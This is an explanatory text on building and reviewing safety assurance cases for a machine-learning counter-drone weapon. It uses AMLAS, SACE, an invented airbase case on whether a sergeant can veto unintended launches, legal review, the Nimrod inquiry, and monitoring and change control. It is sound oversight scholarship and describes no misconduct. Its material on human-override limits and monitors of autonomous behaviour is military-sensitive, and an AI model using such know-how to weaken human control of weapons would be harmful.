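The University of York publishes two guides with ready-made argument patterns for autonomous systems. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a single learned component, such as the software that recognises drones in the airbase's camera images. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain that developers first work out what the component must do for the whole system to be safe, then turn that into measurable requirements. In the remaining four stages, they justify the training data, the training, the verification and the deployment.

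Under AMLAS, verification must be independent of development and should use deliberately difficult data. In a road-sign recognition example, Paterson and colleagues add fog to the images until the software no longer meets its requirement, then compare that fog level with the level expected in normal use. A reviewer at the airbase could ask for the same test to check the visibility limit.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the system as a whole and divides the top claim in two. The developer must show that the system is safe enough both inside its defined operating conditions and when it operates outside them. Version 1.1, issued on 27 July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage.

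Both guides leave gaps that matter for an overseer. AMLAS mainly covers software that learns in advance from labelled examples, though *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to software that learns by trial and error. SACE relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe". It covers one system at a time and only the work done before deployment, and it leaves legal and ethical questions to other guidance. A developer who followed both guides would still need tests like the night shifts to show what a crew notices.

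Published uses of AMLAS include a satellite wildfire alarm, automatic braking for pedestrians and a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. These show that engineers can apply the method, but not that it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) find that assurance for AI-based autonomous systems still falls short of assurance for conventional systems.

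Defence organisations have started to use AMLAS anyway. The British Military Aviation Authority's notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (October 2025) lists it among the guidance that applicants can consider. The notice covers AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, so it doesn't settle how to assure target selection. It recommends keeping the trained software fixed in early applications, and suggests using conventionally built monitors to keep the system's behaviour within bounds. At the airbase, a simple circuit could block every launch into a closed sector, however the software had labelled the object.

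*Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, April 2026) presents a version of AMLAS for naval cameras and similar sensors. This version's requirements become stricter as people move from being in the loop to on the loop.

### A case for the airbase

The top claim is: "Within the stated limits, a trained overseer knows enough in time to stop an unintended engagement." The context has to make each phrase checkable. (All the numbers in this case are invented.)

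- An **unintended engagement** here means a launch at a friendly or civilian aircraft flying at up to 50 m/s.
- **To stop it** means to veto at least 95% of such launches before the interceptor leaves.
- **Trained** means that the sergeant has finished the ordinary course and practised with simulated faults in the past six months.
- **The limits** are visibility above 1 km, a flight list no more than two minutes old, one console per sergeant and no more than two objects that need checking at once.

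The time budget sets the last limit. Based on response times from the trials, a sergeant who checks two slow objects in turn would exceed the available 80 seconds less than 2% of the time. With three objects, far more responses would be late.

The night-shift test supports the top claim directly. The six smaller claims give reasons to expect the result to hold on nights that differ from the test, and show which part to examine if it does not.

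| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Information:** the sergeant's sources can distinguish friendly aircraft from drones. | An analyst compared 40 pairs of similar situations and found a source that differed in each. | A light aircraft with no radio, transponder or flight plan might still look like a drone. |
| **Time:** the sergeant can finish a check before launch. | 95% of responses took 40 seconds or less, counting trials with no response as late. | Sergeants who expect no fault may respond more slowly. |
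| **Display:** the console shows each fault and conflict promptly. | Engineers disconnected every sensor and data feed in turn and timed the change on the screen. | One network fault could corrupt both the label and the flight list. |
| **Prediction:** the sergeant can foresee the next launch. | When testers froze the exercise, sergeants correctly predicted the next action nine times in ten. | The system may behave unexpectedly near another base's defences. |
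| **Training:** the sergeants on the roster perform like those in the test. | Testers chose sergeants at random and retested some after six months. | Skills may fade faster after a long quiet period. |
| **Lost links:** the launchers hold fire at slow objects if they lose the console. | Engineers cut the connection 200 times during simulated attacks. | A radar fault could make a helicopter's speed look too high. |

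A reviewer shouldn't average their confidence in these claims, because the case can fail if one of them is false. Someone who is 95% sure of each claim may be only 70% sure that all six are true, since six 5% doubts can add up to 30%. Some researchers propose more elaborate calculations of confidence in an argument, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that practitioners would get trustworthy results from them. Reviewers can use the simple sum to see how much small doubts could add up, but not to score the case.

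Someone must decide how to handle each remaining doubt. The developer can gather more evidence, the reviewer can impose a limit that makes the doubt irrelevant, or a named official can accept the risk in writing. For the light aircraft, the reviewer might require the sergeant's approval for any launch in a sector without a working camera. The commander could then accept the smaller remaining risk.

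### How to review it

A reviewer who starts with the developer's strongest evidence may have formed a favourable opinion before reaching the doubts. A safer order is:

1. **Compare the limits with the planned use.** If visibility drops below 1 km on 60 nights a year, the case does not cover those nights, however good the evidence is.
2. **List ways the oversight could fail, before reading the developer's list.** A serious failure that appears only on the reviewer's list may mean that the developer didn't look hard enough.
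3. **Follow one bad night through all six claims.** With the camera down and an unlisted helicopter approaching, the reviewer should be able to point to what the sergeant would see, when, and what would prompt a veto.
4. **Ask who produced the evidence and who set the pass mark.** The tests can show that sergeants stop 95% of wrong launches, but an accountable official has to decide whether missing one in 20 is acceptable.
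5. **Reproduce the results that matter most.**

Some of the most important checks take little effort. The reviewer can disconnect the north camera and watch the console, cut the link to the launchers, and recalculate the slow response times from the original logs. The reviewer can also compare a month of flight lists with the control tower's records to see how often a flight was missing from the lists.

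The reviewer can also give a surprise fault to three sergeants who weren't in the test. Three catches would be far too few to confirm a claimed 95% catch rate, but two misses would cast serious doubt on it, because three sergeants with that rate would produce two or more misses less than 1% of the time.

The reviewer should reject the case if any of these is true:

- Overseers need more time than they have in the situations the weapon is meant for.
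- The developer withholds the original records, or changed the pass mark after seeing the results.
- The reviewer cannot reproduce a result on which the top claim depends.
- A remaining doubt could lead to many deaths and no practical limit would contain it.

Rejecting the case also carries a risk, because the base may have no other defence against drones. The Department of Defense directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, so removing all risk by never firing would not meet the definition. The reviewer should therefore ask what will defend the base in the meantime.

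### When narrower limits are enough

The reviewer can approve a narrower use if the problem arises only in conditions that people can recognise and avoid. In the airbase test, the 24 trials in fog were enough to show only that the catch rate was at least 88%. The reviewer could approve automatic fire in clear weather and require the sergeant's approval for each launch in fog.

That solution requires someone or something to detect the fog in time. Hawkins and colleagues explain that a system can detect the limit of its operating conditions too late, detect it when it hasn't been reached, or switch back and forth when conditions hover near it. In their example, a ship that steers itself only in wide channels could repeatedly hand control to a crew that isn't ready as the channel narrows and widens.

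If visibility at the airbase wavered around 1 km, the sergeant could similarly lose track of whether the next launch needed approval. A wider margin would help prevent this and allow for errors in the visibility sensor. For example, the system might start requesting approval when visibility fell to 1.5 km and return to automatic fire only after visibility had stayed above 2 km for 20 minutes.

### The legal review

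Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its directive requires a legal review when the armed services acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

Lawyers can use much of the same assurance case, although they ask different questions of it:

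- **Can the user direct the weapon at lawful targets?** The information and prediction claims bear on this, together with the software's error rates in each condition.
- **Can someone suspend an attack that becomes unlawful?** The claims on time, display and lost links show when this is realistic.
- **Can the commander estimate the harm to civilians?** The lawyers need the failure rates, the likely paths of wreckage and the number of people underneath.

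Article 36 sets no numerical pass mark, so meeting the 95% target doesn't make the weapon lawful. A legal review can't approve every future attack, because the commander still has to judge the circumstances at the time. But the lawyers may conclude that a particular use is lawful only if a sergeant is at the console and the flight list is working. If they do, the commander's orders need to include those conditions.

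The two review teams should exchange results. If lawyers rely on the sergeant's ability to stop a launch and testers later find that the sergeant usually acts too late, the lawyers need to reconsider their conclusion. An engineer who treats the legal review as separate paperwork might never tell them about the finding.

### Do assurance cases confirm what people already believe?

On 2 September 2006, a mid-air fire destroyed the RAF surveillance aircraft Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that a careful one would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

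The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years to prepare and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that people had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed other failings of the military's safety cases, including excessive length, audits that checked only the process, and too little input from operators. The inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

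Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who developed the hazard-analysis method testers can use to choose faults for the airbase test, thinks the problem goes beyond one bad document. Her best-known critique is *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her criticism as being that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, where people seek evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. An engineer who has to show that a system is safe will naturally collect successful tests. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson also describes a "paperwork culture" in which people write elaborate safety arguments but do little to make the system safe.

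Some supporters of safety cases accept part of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who also helped write SACE, reject some objections but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

Others doubt that the format is to blame. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, reports that companies presented the same material for the same equipment whether or not the regulator required a safety case, with no systematic bias that the writer could see. This is one specialist's experience, but the point is reasonable, because an engineer filling in a checklist can also look only for evidence that the system is safe.

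The usual remedy is to have independent people look for evidence that would defeat the case. The Nimrod inquiry shows that formal independence isn't enough, since the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod case. At the airbase, the challengers should have their own access to the console, time to run their own tests and no stake in the delivery date. The developer should have to answer each objection in writing or accept a narrower claim.

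The reviewer can also test the challengers by planting flaws in a copy of the case. Suppose the challengers find seven of ten planted flaws and 14 real ones. If real flaws are about as easy to find as planted ones, the challengers have found roughly 70% of the real flaws, so about six of the 20 or so remain. Real flaws are probably harder to find, in which case more than six remain.

There is good reason to expect independent challenge to help, but little direct evidence that it does. Habli and colleagues point out that hardly any research has tested whether safety cases work. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases are effective as a tool for regulators. The reviewer should therefore judge a challenge team by what it tested and found, and should check how hard the team looked if it reports no objections.

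### What to record in service

After the system enters service, its own log can show an investigator why it fired, but not why the sergeant let it. The base should therefore also record:

- the screen as the sergeant saw it, including which pages were open and which alarms were muted
- every command, and whether the launchers confirmed it
- radio and telephone calls
- the sensor data, labels, settings and software version
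- what each object later turned out to be, according to a source outside the system.

The clocks on the console and the launchers have to agree. If the console's clock runs three seconds behind, a veto pressed two seconds after launch will appear in the combined log one second before the launch. Investigators could wrongly conclude that the sergeant acted in time and the launcher failed to respond to the command.

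Sergeants also need to know how the base will use the recordings. If every mistake leads to punishment, they may stop reporting the near misses that the recordings don't capture, such as a veto they almost forgot to press.

### Comparing the case with events

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires monitoring of both an AI system's performance and its surroundings. Paterson and colleagues similarly distinguish online monitoring, which checks whether the software still meets its requirements while it runs, from offline monitoring, which checks whether wider changes have made the requirements themselves inadequate.

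In one reported case, an unforeseen hazard emerged when an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer was in use. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team revised its original hazard analysis after finding this problem, which a count of correct diagnoses would have missed. The airbase system might likewise label every helicopter correctly, but too late for the sergeant to check the labels.

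Every prediction in the case should have a figure that would trigger an investigation. Suppose the developer predicted five wrong hostile labels a year. If they occur at random at that rate, a given month will have three or more less than 1% of the time, so three in a month is a sensible trigger. It would still cause a false alarm in about one year in ten, which is acceptable for the sake of catching a real change early.

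An accident-free record is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. A system that has made 300 launches without a wrong one could still have a true error rate as high as one in 100. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" rested on this kind of record.

Near misses provide more information than accidents because there are more of them. The base should count late vetoes, wrong labels that the software corrected before launch, and friendly aircraft that escaped only because they happened to turn away. It should also track how often each crew intervenes. A fall in vetoes could mean that the software has improved or that the crew has stopped checking. The base can find out which by giving the crew surprise faults in a simulator.

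### Changes that reopen the review

Topcu and colleagues recommend that an assurance argument adapt as its context changes, in a way that everyone concerned can follow. The approval should therefore list the changes that would end or suspend it.

| Change | Example at the airbase | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Software | An update alters the labels, the console or what happens when the link fails. | Display and prediction, using the same recorded flights on both versions |
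| Opponent | Attackers start to imitate medical flights or jam the ambulance radio. | Information and time |
| Place | The system moves to a base with a hospital 8 km away. | Information, time and the flight list |
| Crew | One sergeant takes over two consoles, or reservists replace the trained team. | Time and training, with new tests on people |
| Results | Wrong labels reach the trigger, or a veto comes too late. | The claim that failed, and any other that relied on the same evidence |

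The new hospital shows how an unchanged system can become unsafe. A flight list updated every two minutes works for the current hospital, which is 15 km away. The new hospital is 8 km away, and a helicopter leaving it at 50 m/s would come within the 4 km firing range in 80 seconds, so the system could fire at it before the flight appeared on the list.

The American directive already requires a new senior review after some major changes. It also calls for extra testing of each new or revised operating state, as directed by the Pentagon's test office. If engineers change how the system moves between states, the whole system may need testing again. For example, an update that let the launchers return to automatic fire after a lost link could create a dangerous sequence even if each state worked properly on its own.

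JSP 936 requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after an update, because retraining can make software lose an ability it had. Sergeants who learned which errors the old version made may need a separate test.

The approval should also state what happens while a review is open. If the system keeps operating as before, the people responsible have little reason to finish the review. Returning to narrower limits during the review, such as requiring approval for every launch at a slow object, protects friendly aircraft. An expiry date, perhaps after a year, would catch gradual changes that nobody reported.

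### Secrecy and urgent use

Much of this material has to be secret. An enemy who learned that the airbase system performs poorly in fog with the north camera down would know when to attack. JSP 936 requires software trained on classified data to carry at least the same classification, and combining the data may raise the classification further. An outside expert may therefore be unable to examine the model even if disclosing the argument about it would do little harm.

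The public often can't find out whether a review took place. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon after the 2023 update. In 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) had to rely on public documents, and they note that classified rules of engagement might contain more detail about what operators must do.

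A government could still disclose a good deal without helping an attacker. It could publish the top claim in general terms, the number of operators tested, who challenged the case and whether the approval had lapsed. Specialists with security clearance, chosen by someone outside the weapon programme, could examine the rest and report to a legislative committee. Most independent researchers would still be unable to examine the secret material, so the government should not present their silence as agreement.

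The American directive allows even internal senior review to be waived in urgent cases. The weapon must still undergo a separate legal review, but the directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and doesn't require officials to list their unresolved doubts.

Troops under daily drone attack may well be safer with a partly tested defence than with none, but an urgent approval should name the missing evidence, impose tighter limits until it arrives and expire on a fixed date. JSP 936 similarly asks teams that cannot yet meet its requirements to understand the risk and plan how to comply. If the airbase system had to enter service before anyone had tested tired sergeants, the commander could allow automatic fire only when no friendly aircraft were nearby, while testers ran the missing night-shift tests over the following month.
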